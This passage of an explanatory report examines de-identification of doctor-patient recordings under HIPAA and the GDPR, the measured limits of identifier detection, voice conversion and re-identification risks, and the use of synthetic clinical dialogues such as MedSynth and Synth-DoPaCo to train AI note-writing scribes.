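Researchers can share MIMIC because the hospital first removed the details that identified its patients. Maria's visit would be harder to de-identify because she names her employer in the middle of a sentence about chest pain, talks about her brother, and has a voice that anyone who knows her would recognise.

### Two American standards and a European one

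HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification, both described in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. Under the first, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier of the patient or the patient's relatives, household or employer. These include names, phone and record numbers, places smaller than a state, dates more exact than the year, ages over 89, voice prints, and any other unique characteristic. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

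The alternative, Expert Determination, requires a person with suitable statistical experience to find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and to document the analysis. This method is more flexible. For example, an expert might let a transcript keep the month of the visit if only a few trusted researchers will receive it.

HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of re-identification. It also interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly, so a hospital doesn't have it just because it has read studies on re-identification. But the hospital would have to remove a job title such as "former president of the State University" because it comes close to identifying the patient. The hospital may keep doctors' names.

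European law sets a higher bar. Data are anonymous under the GDPR only if the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) offers three tests in a draft for consultation, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data that pass all three are safely anonymous:

- No combination of details is unique to one person.
- Nobody can link a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
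- Nobody can use the data to infer something specific and meaningful about an identifiable person.

A transcript of a fifteen-minute visit will nearly always fail the first test, because no two patients say exactly the same things. Its holder must then assess whether anyone could realistically single Maria out. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban.

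| | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 kinds of identifier are gone | Risk is "very small" | Likelihood of identification is insignificant |
| Whose abilities matter | Those the hospital actually knows about | An expected recipient's | Those of anyone likely to get the data, sometimes including thieves |
| Maria's age and type of work | May stay | May stay if the expert agrees | May stay only if nobody could realistically use them to single her out |

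The EDPB also warns against calling data "de-identified" when people are still identifiable. A transcript that is legally de-identified in Ohio could therefore be personal data in Ireland. This is unlikely to change soon. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 on a position that keeps the GDPR's current definition of personal data.

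### Cleaning Maria's transcript

The software searches the transcript for identifiers and either masks each one or replaces it with a realistic substitute. The names below are invented.

| Maria's transcript | Masked | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria" | [NAME] | "Elena" |
| "my brother Danny" | "my brother [NAME]" | "my brother Paul" |
| "at Harlow Foods" | "at [EMPLOYER]" | "at Brennan Foods" |
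| "here in Ashby Falls" | "here in [PLACE]" | "here in Northgate" |
| "since March 3rd" | "since [DATE]" | "since April 14th" |
| "58" | "58" | "58" |
| "a pressure when I lift crates" | unchanged | unchanged |

Masking names is simpler than replacing them with fake ones, but it makes any missed name easy to spot. If the software masks "Maria" eleven times and overlooks "Mrs Lopez" once, the reader knows that Lopez is her real name. If the software replaces names instead, a real name it misses looks like another fake. Each person must keep the same fake name throughout, though, or the transcript will seem to involve extra people. Software can also shift every date by the same number of days, which preserves the time between events, but anyone who learns one true date can work out the others.

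Recall is the share of identifiers that the software finds, and precision is the share of flagged passages that are identifiers. If the transcript contains 10 identifiers and the software flags 12 passages, 9 of them correctly, recall is 90% and precision is 75%. The missed identifier may reveal Maria's identity. The three false alarms damage the medical content, for example if the software mistakes "Parkinson's" for a surname. F1 weights recall and precision equally, but a hospital that plans to release transcripts should care more about recall.

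### What the software finds

The oldest tools use rules that match patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and check words against lists of names and places. Trained taggers learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers, then label each word of a new text. A language model can work from written instructions alone and use context to identify "Paris" as a patient's name.

Tests on real conversations are rare. Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, used calls to a Chinese psychological crisis hotline, in which callers may give names, addresses and phone numbers. A trained tagger reached an F1 of 0.57 in finding identifying details, and a language model reached 0.86. On short exchanges in which a clinician asks for a patient's name and age before a speech exercise, the tagger scored 0.34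 and the language model 0.91.

The researchers ran the language model, Qwen2.5-32B, on their own computers, so no calls went to an outside company. It did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on a version of the calls with fictitious details. Much of its success came from instructions fitted to each dataset, such as a reminder that a caller's state of mind is not an identifier. The gap between the model and taggers may be smaller elsewhere, since a tagger trained on Chinese medical conversations could well have done better.

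Results on written notes show why a hospital should test a tagger on its own text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a tagger trained on one collection found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. *SHIELD* (2026) measured the recall of four taggers on a varied set of clinical notes:

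| Kind of identifier | Recall of the four taggers |
|---|---|
| Dates | 99% for all four |
| Record and other ID numbers | 82–99% |
| Phone numbers | 83–95% |
| Patient names | 76–90% |
| Locations | 0%, 0%, 85% and 87% |

Two of the taggers found no locations because their training data did not include that category. Either would have left Ashby Falls in Maria's transcript. More than 40% of the words these two taggers flagged as doctors' names were something else.

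### How many transcripts still contain an identifier

Even high recall leaves many transcripts with a leak. If software finds each identifier with probability r, and a transcript contains n of them, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − rⁿ

With 98% recall and ten identifiers, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Longer visits do worse.

| Recall | At least one left, 10 identifiers | At least one left, 30 identifiers |
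|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 96% |
| 95% | 40% | 79% |
| 98% | 18% | 45% |
| 99% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 3% |

If recall on the hotline calls was about the same as the F1 of 0.86, roughly 78% of calls with ten identifiers would still contain at least one after de-identification.

The formula assumes that misses are independent. In practice they cluster, since software that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time. Fewer transcripts therefore contain missed identifiers, but those transcripts contain more of them, and the patients affected are likely to be those whose names were rare in the training data.

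These leaks also matter legally. Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove every listed identifier it can recognise, including those in free text. The EDPB would regard a whole collection as personal data if even some of the people in it remained identifiable, unless the holder kept those people's records separate. A hospital that cleans 100,000 transcripts with software and no human review is therefore probably better off having an expert assess the remaining risk than claiming it has removed every identifier.

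A second check helps if it catches identifiers the first one missed. Two independent passes with 98% recall would together miss one identifier in 2,500, and only about 0.4% of transcripts with ten identifiers would still contain one. But two checks often miss the same identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes identifiers missed by both the de-identification software and the reference labels used to grade it. Published recall figures may therefore be somewhat too high.

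### Identifying Maria without her name

Suppose a transcript omits Maria's name, town and employer to comply with Safe Harbor. It can still name her state and show that she is a 58-year-old woman who lifts crates at a packing plant. A state of 5 million people has about 32,000 women aged 58. If one in 200 of them works at such a plant, about 160 remain. If one in 20 of those saw a doctor about chest pain that year, eight remain, and if one in ten of those has a brother with an addiction, probably only Maria is left.

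The fractions are guesses, but the number of candidates will shrink quickly whatever the exact values. A rare disease shrinks it faster. If an illness affects one person in 100,000, the state has about 50 patients, and probably no more than one of them is 58. To recognise Maria, someone would already need to know several of these facts, as a colleague at the plant might. That person could then read everything else she told her doctor.

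Removing more detail would protect the patient, but some of it is medical evidence. Her mention of lifting crates matters because pain on exertion suggests a heart problem. The software could change "lift crates at a packing plant" to "do heavy lifting at work", which keeps the link to exertion without revealing the workplace. HHS notes in its guidance that narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle may readily allow identification.

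Language models can do this kind of re-identification quickly and cheaply. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, used one to match redacted clinical notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to patients. The attack identified the patients in 9% of the notes even after the best of three de-identification tools had processed them. The researchers used the hospital's own data, which gave them more to match against than an outsider would usually have, so the result is a better guide to what a dishonest employee could do.

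An outsider can instead identify people by searching the web. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave language models with web search a set of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names. The models linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific publications, which in some cases identified the person. Scientists describe their published work, so they are easier to find than a packing plant worker. A patient whose accident was in the local news would also be easier to find.

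Models can also guess masked words. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) tested this on Wikipedia biographies, European court rulings and synthetic clinical notes. The system searched background documents for relevant passages, then used them to fill in the masked words, and recovered up to 80% of them. It recovered more when it had more background material, so the 80% figure applies to a very well-informed attacker. A hospital could run such an attack on its own transcripts before releasing them.

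### Changing the voice

Removing a patient's name from a transcript doesn't remove it from the recording. Bleeping out the name in the recording would still leave the patient's voice, which could identify them. A hospital that wants only to train a note-writing model can avoid this problem by releasing transcripts alone, but developers of speech recognition need the audio.

Voice conversion replaces one voice with another and is meant to keep the words and timing. A neural voice converter separates what someone says from how their voice sounds, then generates the same speech in a target voice. Simpler methods raise or lower the pitch or shift the resonances of the vocal tract. The most drastic method discards the original audio and uses a speech generator to read out the transcript.

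To test the protection, researchers use software that judges whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The software can wrongly accept a stranger or reject the true speaker. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where both mistakes are equally common. A rate near 0% means the software recognises the voice reliably, and 50% means it does no better than chance.

Cui and colleagues compared five methods on 14 tasks in which software detects an illness from speech. The table leaves out one of their two ways of shifting resonances.

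| Method | Equal error rate | What happens to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the pitch by three semitones | Mostly above 40% | More transcription errors |
| Shift the resonances | Lowest of the five | Keeps words and emotion best |
| Neural voice conversion | 43–51% | Loses much of the pitch contour |
| Transcribe and read out | 34–54% | Clear words, but a new rhythm and melody |

The best method for removing a speaker's identity depends on the illness. When a reading of the transcript replaced the original recording, software could barely detect voice disorders, because the damaged voice was the evidence. Detection of depression and dementia was less affected, probably because word choice and pauses also carry signs of them. No single method met the researchers' standards for privacy and accuracy on more than 8 of the 14 tasks. Their system, in which a language model tries methods and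 adjusts its choice after each test, met them on all 14.

The privacy standard was lenient, since it required an equal error rate of only 20%, at which the software is right four times out of five. The average was better, at 34%, against an attacker trained on converted speech. A pitch shift also protects privacy less than its score suggests, because someone who knows the method can reverse it.

The team has already used its system to share a suicide-risk dataset of 1,223 people with a laboratory in Shanghai. Clinicians rated recordings from it 4.78 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but 3.56 for keeping the sound of the voice.

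### AegisVox

The most detailed test on medical conversations comes from Oracle Health, which sells record systems to hospitals. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AegisVox*, published it in October. They used 390 recordings, 63.6 hours in all: the 57 PriMock57 consultations, the 272 acted practice interviews described earlier, and 61 simulated emergency calls in French. The system works in five steps:

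1. Speech recognition transcribes the recording, and another program labels the speakers.
2. GPT-5.4 reads the whole transcript, lists the identifiers and chooses one substitute for each, to use throughout the conversation.
3. A voice converter gives each speaker a new voice from a pool of 4,062, and changes everything that person says.
4. A speech generator speaks again only the turns that contain a substitute. The researchers compared two generators, VoiceCraft and F5-TTS.
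5. The system joins the pieces into one recording.

In 1,051 synthetic clinical queries, GPT-5.4 found 95% of the identifiers it was told to look for, and 94% of what it flagged was correct. It found only 72% of everything that the test's creators regarded as identifying, which included facilities and organisations. It was told to skip organisations unless their names indicate a place, so it would probably leave in the name of Maria's employer, even though HIPAA's list covers it. It was also told to leave a passage unchanged when unsure, which avoids wrong removals but leaves more identifiers in the text, although for privacy it is more important to remove them all.

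The next table shows the results for the audio. GPT-5.4 also checked the medical facts by comparing a new transcript of each audio version with 25,778 facts from the original conversations.

| Measure | Original audio | New voice only | New voice, VoiceCraft | New voice, F5-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute present (601 planned) | – | – | 75% | 89% |
| Original identifier still present | – | – | 3.5% | 4.7% |
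| Unclear whether it is still present | – | – | 15% | 7% |
| Medical facts preserved | 97.0% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| Medical facts contradicted | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Equal error rate, whole conversation | – | 36.9% | 36.5% | 36.7% |

If all the unclear cases were leaks, 11% of the F5-TTS edits and 19% of the VoiceCraft edits would still contain the original identifier. In one recording, a doctor said the patient's name, Doris, twice in a row, and the system changed only the first mention, to "Nina". The test made one substitution at a time, so a full run might have replaced the second mention too.

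F5-TTS was better than VoiceCraft at inserting substitutes, but it contradicted more medical facts and was worse at hiding the speaker in the edited passages, where its equal error rate was 11 points lower. This difference in privacy does not show up in the figures for whole conversations, because most turns contain no identifier and so are the same in both versions.

An equal error rate of 37% means that the attacker is wrong more than a third of the time, which is much better than no protection but far from anonymous. The speaker-matching software scored the patient's original and converted voices as less alike than two strangers' voices, probably because AegisVox is designed to pick a new voice unlike the old one. An attacker who knows this can look for the worst match. Singh and colleagues did not test an attacker trained on converted speech, who could do better still.

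### What cleaning does to notes and models

The largest loss in AegisVox came from changing the voice. The share of facts preserved fell by 19 points before the system edited any names, and only 77% of the facts rated critical survived. Some of the loss came from speech recognition mishearing the converted voices, so human listeners might have understood more. But a developer's own software will also have to transcribe those voices and could make similar errors.

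The loss may also be smaller than GPT-5.4 estimated. On a sample of 600 facts, GPT-5.4 judged that voice conversion had preserved 76%, while a second model, Qwen3-32B, estimated 91%. The two models often disagreed about individual facts, and no clinician resolved the disagreements. But most of these recordings were cleaner than a clinic would produce. When the researchers added room noise before processing, the share of conversations that kept their order of events fell by 12 points.

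Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write clinical notes from the altered recordings. The notes kept about 72% of the facts with either speech generator, but those based on F5-TTS contained more contradictions (1.8% versus 1.3%). Any summary leaves some facts out, and the study gives no matching figure for notes from the original audio, so it is unclear how much of the missing 28% is due to the altered voices.

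Removing identifying words seems to do less harm. Cui and colleagues found no significant drop in their software's ability to classify recordings after masking the private passages. Vakili and Dalianis (2022), in *Utility Preservation of Clinical Text After De-identification*, trained and tested language models on Swedish health records and found that automatic de-identification did not reduce the records' usefulness. This makes sense because patients' names are rarely necessary for teaching a model medicine.

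De-identification could still harm a note-writing model in two ways. The software sometimes removes clinical information along with the identifiers, an error that recall scores don't measure. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) set out to measure this loss for tools built on language models. Masking can also cause errors, because a model trained on transcripts full of "[DATE]" may write "[DATE]" in a new patient's note or learn to ignore when a symptom began. Realistic substitutes avoid this if the software makes the same changes in the transcript and the note. If the transcript says that Elena's pain began on April 14th and the note still says March 3rd, the model learns to invent dates.

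A hospital can measure these effects before it relies on cleaned data by fine-tuning, inside its own network, one copy of a model on a few hundred original transcripts and another on the cleaned versions. Clinicians can then compare the notes that the two copies write for the same new visits.

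## Synthetic conversations as training data

A developer who doesn't want to rely on de-identification can have a language model invent both the visit and a matching note. Each synthetic conversation costs less than a dollar and doesn't require patient consent if it isn't based on a real record. However, a model trained on these conversations may adapt to the way language models write instead of the way real patients talk.

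### Three ways to make a pair

One way to make synthetic conversations is to start from an existing note and write the conversation that could have produced it. *NoteChat* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this with case reports from medical journals, taken from a collection of 167,000. Software lists the medical terms in a report, and GPT-3.5 drafts a conversation that puts them in a sensible order. Two copies of GPT-3.5 then play the doctor and the patient while the software crosses off each term that comes up. Finally, GPT-3.5 rewrites the result twice, following ten rules from human experts, such as letting the patient describe the basic symptoms.

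Five medical practitioners read samples and found that the conversations covered too much of the note and that patients sometimes talked like professionals. In a sample that GPT-4 wrote for comparison, the patient recites what an MRI scan showed in three neck positions. NoteChat's version was usually better, although in two of its samples the doctor asks for the medical records and the patient hands them over.

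Das, Albassam and Sun (2024), in *Synthetic Patient-Physician Dialogue Generation from Clinical Notes Using LLM*, use a single copy of GPT-3.5 in a method called SynDial. Software scores each conversation on how many words it shares with the note and, where a human-written conversation exists, on how closely the two match. If the score is too low, GPT-3.5 tries again, making at most three attempts, and the software keeps the best one. Scoring shared words rewards copying from the note. SynDial's conversations had a word overlap of 0.52 with their notes, compared with 0.38 for NoteChat's. Das and colleagues treat the higher figure as a strength, but human-written conversations from the same collection scored only 0.35 in Wang and colleagues' test, so NoteChat's overlap is closer to that of human-written conversations.

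The model can also invent the note. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues built their MedSynth collection this way, generating each pair of note and conversation from only a diagnosis code. In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, Stolte and Fetzer (2026) had a model fill in a structured form for German consultations about sexually transmitted infections, then write a matching conversation. If a field is marked "not discussed", the conversation must leave that topic out, so the developer knows which facts a correct record should contain.

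The third way is role play that doesn't start from a note. *Generating Synthetic Doctor-Patient Conversations for Long-form Audio Summarization* (Labrak, Grünert and colleagues, 2026) combines 100 invented doctors with 200 invented patients. The model Gemma 3 27B writes one turn at a time, given only the speaker's character description and the conversation so far. A speech generator then voices the conversation, and another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, writes the note.

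| Collection | Starting point | Models that wrote the text | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoteChat | Published case reports | GPT-3.5 | Drawn from 167,000 reports |
| SynDial | Notes from MTS-Dialog and MIMIC-IV | GPT-3.5 | About 100 conversations |
| MedSynth | A diagnosis code | GPT-4o | 10,035 pairs |
| Synth-DoPaCo (Labrak and colleagues) | Two invented people and a reason for the visit | Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 Thinking | 8,800 pairs, with 1,329 hours of audio |

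### From a diagnosis code to a finished pair

MedSynth's pipeline is the easiest to follow from start to finish. The team counted how often each diagnosis code appeared in 800 million American insurance claims and kept about 2,000 of the most common. One of them would fit Maria: "chest pain, unspecified", with 4.4 million claims. GPT-4o carries out every step after that:

1. It chooses a suitable doctor, such as a family physician, and fills in 13 variables for the visit, including the patient's job, habits, medical history and test results.
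2. In the role of judge, it rejects the scenario if the medicine is wrong or the story implausible, or if fewer than four of the 13 variables differ from earlier scenarios for the same code. It explains the rejection and the first step starts again.
3. It writes a SOAP note, with a note from ACI-Bench as an example of the style.
4. It moves misplaced items. A blood test that the doctor has just ordered belongs in the Plan, and one that already has a result belongs in the Objective section.
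5. It writes a conversation to fit the note, using three ACI-Bench pairs as examples.
6. It adds small talk and checks that everything in the note comes up in the conversation.

Each pair cost about 45 cents. The checks are thorough, but GPT-4o checks its own work, and no step involves a clinician or medical reference book. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues warn that the pipeline does not guarantee medical correctness. They also compared models trained with and without the judge's help. The model trained with it wrote the better note in 23 of 40 cases, a result that would happen by chance about one time in five.

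The final check makes these pairs tidier than real ones. More than half of the facts in the real therapists' notes described earlier had no support in the transcript, whereas a MedSynth conversation is supposed to support the whole note. Training on supported notes is useful for a model that tends to invent things. But the model mostly learns to leave out small talk, so it gets little practice at omitting a remark like Maria's about her brother, which is medically interesting but doesn't belong in the note.

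### How much the invented pairs help

To test the pairs, Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small model, Llama-3-8B, on different training sets. In each comparison, two copies wrote notes for the same ACI-Bench test visits, and three language models voted on which note was better. There were 40 test visits, since the published rates are all multiples of 2.5%, or one note in 40, and the clinicians who checked the voting also had 40 notes. A rate of 95% therefore means 38 notes, and 52.5% means 21.

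| Training sets | Notes won by the MedSynth side | ROUGE-1, MedSynth side and other side |
|---|---|---|
| 10,035 MedSynth pairs against 10,035 from NoteChat | 38 of 40 | 0.52 and 0.38 |
| 57 MedSynth pairs against the 57 role-played pairs in PriMock57 | 36 of 40 | 0.47 and 0.17 |
| MedSynth plus 67 ACI-Bench pairs against NoteChat plus the same 67 | 24 of 40 | 0.62 and 0.60 |
| MedSynth plus 67 ACI-Bench pairs against the 67 alone | 21 of 40 | 0.62 and 0.48 |

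The last row matters most to a developer who already has some role-played visits. If adding the 10,035 MedSynth pairs made no difference, the larger training set would still win 21 or more of the 40 notes about 44% of the time, so the votes give no evidence that MedSynth helped. A benefit is still possible, because with 40 notes the true win rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%.

If the two models were equal, a result of 38 out of 40 would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. But MedSynth's win over NoteChat was partly due to layout. NoteChat's notes are patient summaries, and the model trained on them did not keep to the SOAP format, which was one of the voters' criteria. MedSynth's notes imitate the layout of ACI-Bench. Also, one of the three voters was GPT-4o, which wrote MedSynth.

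The results are more favourable on word overlap, where adding MedSynth to the 67 pairs raised ROUGE-1 from 0.48 to 0.62. Adding NoteChat raised it almost as much, so most of the gain probably comes from training on more note-writing examples of any kind. The model had the same ROUGE-2 score (0.23) when trained on MedSynth alone as when trained on the 67 role-played pairs alone. On this test, one role-played visit was therefore worth roughly 150 synthetic ones, although the role-played visits had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test.

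Other studies also suggest that synthetic conversations work better as a supplement than as a replacement. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 on notes from MTS-Dialog, a collection of short written exchanges. Its ROUGE-1 score was 22 with no training, 24 after training on the synthetic NoteChat data, 38 after training on the human-written pairs, and 44 after both. When Das and colleagues added 80 synthetic conversations to 1,200 human-written ones, the score rose from 0.325 to 0.333, a difference too small to be meaningful on a test of 20 notes.

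*EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a different task, predicting a diagnosis while an ambulance crew is still talking to the patient. The models did best after training on both synthetic and "real-world" conversations, but the paper's own comparison table lists the two "real-world" collections as role-played.

Synthetic pairs seem to help most when the starting model is weak. The billion-parameter model for a doctor's own device, described earlier, made major fabrications in most of its notes before training on synthetic pairs and far fewer afterward.

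### From synthetic voices to human ones

All of those tests used text, but a scribe has to work from sound, and synthetic speech is easier to understand than a clinic recording. Labrak and colleagues tried to make their synthetic audio harder with software that adds pauses, interruptions, typing and door knocks, simulates the echo of an eight-square-metre examination room, and makes the patient quieter than the doctor. Whisper's word error rate on this audio was still only 2–3%, compared with 16.5% on the clean acted interviews in the noise experiment described earlier. Labrak and colleagues acknowledge that their audio may be too easy, and did not compare it directly with recordings of real visits.

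The largest test of whether such training carries over to human voices is the Beyond Transcription Challenge, a competition that ended in July 2026. Nine teams trained models on Synth-DoPaCo to write a SOAP note from the audio without first transcribing it. One track allowed models of up to 6 billion parameters and the other up to 36 billion. Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues tested the systems on 600 new synthetic visits and 275 acted ones (*The Beyond Transcription Challenge*, 2026).

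Across all the systems, concept F1 scores on the synthetic and acted visits had a correlation of at least 0.97, so a developer could use synthetic visits to choose between systems. Scores can correlate this closely even if every system does worse on one set, though. Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) won the larger track, where its score fell only slightly, from 0.563 to 0.556. It also won the smaller track, where its score fell from 0.543 to 0.505.

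Invented claims increased much more. The language model Gemma 4 31B measured them by splitting each note into single claims and checking whether the transcript supported each one. The table shows the share of unsupported claims for the top three teams in each track.

| System | Synthetic visits | Acted visits |
|---|---|---|
| TalTech, larger track | 0.08% | 0.30% |
| KUSLP, larger track | 0.17% | 0.42% |
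| NTT-HI-CS, larger track | 0.41% | 2.06% |
| TalTech, smaller track | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| NTT-HI-CS, smaller track | 0.24% | 1.20% |
| KUSLP, smaller track | 0.38% | 3.89% |
| DirectSense, smaller track, no fine-tuning | 2.29% | 4.25% |
| Reference notes | 0.20% | 0.17% |

The winners invented claims about four or five times as often on human voices, and KUSLP's smaller system did so ten times as often. The rates per claim are still low, but they add up over a whole note. If a note has 30 claims and inventions occur at random, about 9% of notes would contain at least one invention at a rate of 0.30%, and about 31% would at 1.25%. The grader also found unsupported claims in the reference notes, so it probably can't distinguish between systems with rates of around 0.2% or lower.

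The best evidence that the synthetic training worked comes from comparing TalTech's smaller system with DirectSense's. Both use the open-weight model Voxtral Mini, but TalTech fine-tuned it on the synthetic visits, while DirectSense only adjusted the instructions. On acted recordings, TalTech's version produced less than a third as many invented claims as DirectSense's. Its coverage of important information was no better, scoring 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.96 for DirectSense.

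### How real the "real" recordings were

Chun and colleagues describe the result as strong transfer from synthetic to real data, but all 275 test conversations were recordings of people acting, and no patients took part. Of these, 272 were the practice interviews described earlier, which focus on respiratory cases and whose makers aimed for high audio quality and few hesitations. These interviews have been public since 2022, so the models that the teams started from could have been trained on them. The other three are private recordings of acted visits made at a workshop.

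Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the reference notes for the acted visits in the same way as for the synthetic ones, so a system that had learned Kimi's way of writing notes from 7,200 training examples would score well on both. Part of the 0.97 may therefore measure how consistently the systems imitate Kimi.

The team ASLP's results show how this can penalise a better note. Its larger system recorded many symptoms that patients said they did not have, such as "denies cough", while the reference notes contained few of these. The scoring software also counted denied symptoms as present. Chun and colleagues estimate that this accounted for more than half of ASLP's shortfall against TalTech on precision. The Gemma grader, which didn't see the reference notes, rated ASLP's notes as more complete than TalTech's. For a patient like Maria, a note without "no pain at rest" would lack one of the most useful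 facts for judging her chest pain.

A system's results on development data can also be a poor guide. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) entered two versions of the system described in *Speech-to-SOAP*. Their concept F1 was almost identical on the synthetic visits that the team used for development, but the scores on new visits were very different:

| Test | Main version | Alternative version |
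|---|---|---|
| Synthetic visits for development | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| New synthetic visits | 0.495 | 0.389 |
| 272 acted interviews | 0.462 | 0.337 |
| 3 workshop recordings | 0.486 | 0.281 |

The alternative's score had already fallen by more than a fifth before it was tested on human voices, so the change of voices can't be the only cause. The score fell further at each step away from the training data, although three recordings are too few to say much about the last step. The main version averages the parameters of three trained models, including the alternative, and the KIT team thinks this averaging made it less dependent on quirks of the synthetic speech. A developer with only the development scores could easily have chosen the wrong version.

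Training on transcripts instead of synthetic audio may be a simpler safeguard. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Olev and Alumäe (2026) of TalTech trained their larger model on written transcripts and used audio only during testing. Its score was 0.008 lower on acted visits than on synthetic ones, while the score of their smaller model, which they had trained on synthetic audio, was 0.038 lower. They suggest that the larger model could not overfit to synthetic voices because it was not trained on them, but it also has eight times as many parameters, which may explain the difference. If they are right, a developer could avoid using the roughly 2,500 hours of graphics processor time that Labrak and colleagues needed to generate speech. Olev and Alumäe have not yet tested their models on recordings of real visits.

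### Mistakes that come from the generating model

A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes. Labrak and colleagues found that even large open-weight models invented plausible details when writing reference notes, such as a fuller physical examination than the doctor had performed. The models also made findings sound more specific, for example by calling a cold a "viral illness" when the conversation did not support it. The team therefore had Kimi K2 first list the facts, each with a supporting quotation, and then write the note from that list without seeing the transcript. This worked well against inventions but did not restore facts that Kimi left off the list, which may be why the reference notes record so few symptoms that patients denied having.

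Mistakes in the conversation itself are harder to catch. If GPT-4o's information about treating a condition is outdated, the error can enter the scenario, pass GPT-4o's own check and end up in both the note and the conversation, so the two still agree. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model may favour certain questions, such as ones about the diabetes drug metformin, or link a condition to a particular group of people.

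Speech generators also make mistakes. When the KIT team listened to Synth-DoPaCo, they found passages where the speech was unrelated to the transcript. The notes for these visits contain facts that nobody says in the recording, so training on them could teach an AI scribe to make up facts. Removing the faulty passages didn't improve the team's scores, perhaps because there were few of them or because the test visits had the same fault.

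### Conversations that sound alike

When Labrak and colleagues simply asked Gemma to write conversations from first visits to a doctor, they got 2,800 conversations with only three different doctor-patient pairs, and most had the same reason for the visit. Randomly choosing the characters and one of 724 reasons for the visit fixed the repetition, but the characters still did not talk like people in a clinic.

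| Average words per turn | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Synth-DoPaCo | 50 | 56 |
| Three acted visits | 30 | 14 |
| PriMock57, acted remote consultations | 19 | 12 |

Synthetic patients speak about four times as long per turn as acted ones. They often give in one paragraph the facts that would otherwise come out over several short exchanges, so a model trained on these visits gets little practice at combining facts from different turns. Labrak and colleagues tried showing Gemma examples from the acted visits, but Gemma copied their topics and personalities, and its language didn't become much simpler. MedSynth has a similar limit because the example notes that guided the style of its 10,035 pairs came from ACI-Bench's 67 training visits.

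Stolte and Fetzer measured how varied sets of conversations were. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then estimated how many independent ways the conversations differed. A set of 51 German conversations generated with a simple prompt scored 9.2. A set of 51 from a pipeline that varied the characters, style and order of topics scored 23.3, between the scores of two collections of human dialogue (18.3 and 24.3).

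Variety also improved training. The researchers used each set to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in the consultation form, then tested it on 28 acted conversations. The model filled in 52.5% of the fields correctly before training, 57.5% after the uniform set and 64.8% after the varied one. The comparison somewhat favours the varied set, because the actors read scripts from the same pipeline and the uniform set used an older version of the form. But 51 conversations are very few, so a developer can probably gain more from varying invented visits than from making thousands more of them.

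### Rare cases

Synthetic data can be better than real data for conditions that are uncommon but not extremely rare. MedSynth has five pairs for each diagnosis code, however common the condition, while a random sample of 10,035 insurance claims would contain at most about one case of the least common condition on MedSynth's list. Developers can also use synthetic data to fill a known gap. *Synthetic Doctor-Patient Dialogue Generation for Robust Medical ASR* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses synthetic dialogues to widen the vocabulary of speech recognisers, so a scribe could be trained to recognise the name of a new drug before any patient has mentioned it.

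Very rare conditions are still missing from these datasets. MedSynth leaves out nearly 53,000 less common codes from the same insurance data. For NoteChat, Wang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to skip exceptionally rare cases to maintain the quality of the conversations. NoteChat still overrepresents unusual cases because doctors tend to publish them, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on it might overtreat people with common illnesses.

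Synth-DoPaCo lacks unusual visits as well as unusual diseases. Every conversation is a first visit in English between two people, so there are no examples of a husband answering for his wife or a patient returning to discuss a test result. A model trained without examples of these situations may handle them badly, and testing it on more conversations from the same generator wouldn't reveal the problem.

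### Real patients behind the seeds

The privacy of a synthetic conversation depends on the source it was generated from. MedSynth is safe in this respect because it starts from diagnosis codes, and NoteChat starts from material already published in medical journals. Other pipelines start from patients' records or recordings.

Ge and colleagues used 4,417 de-identified reports from an American ambulance service to generate 4,414 conversations with an average of about five speakers each. Their software compares the medical terms in each conversation plan and draft with those in the report, and sends the text back to the model until no terms are missing or added. This is the strictest accuracy check in any of these pipelines, but it also means that each conversation contains most of the medical content of one real person's report, and the team has published the conversations. The original de-identification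 is almost the only protection for the people in those reports, so an unusual combination of injuries and circumstances could still identify someone.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, started with recordings of 256 real cardiology consultations in China. They processed the recordings with speech recognition and language models on local computers, and six people checked the de-identified transcripts against the audio. From each consultation they extracted a profile of the patient, then varied it by shifting the age by up to five years and changing traits such as mood and manner of speaking. This produced 9,714 conversations, about 38 for each real patient. If Maria had been one of these patients, she might appear as a cheerful woman of 53 in one conversation and an anxious woman of 63 in another. The changes make her harder to recognise,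 but a distinctive detail in her profile could appear in several of the conversations.

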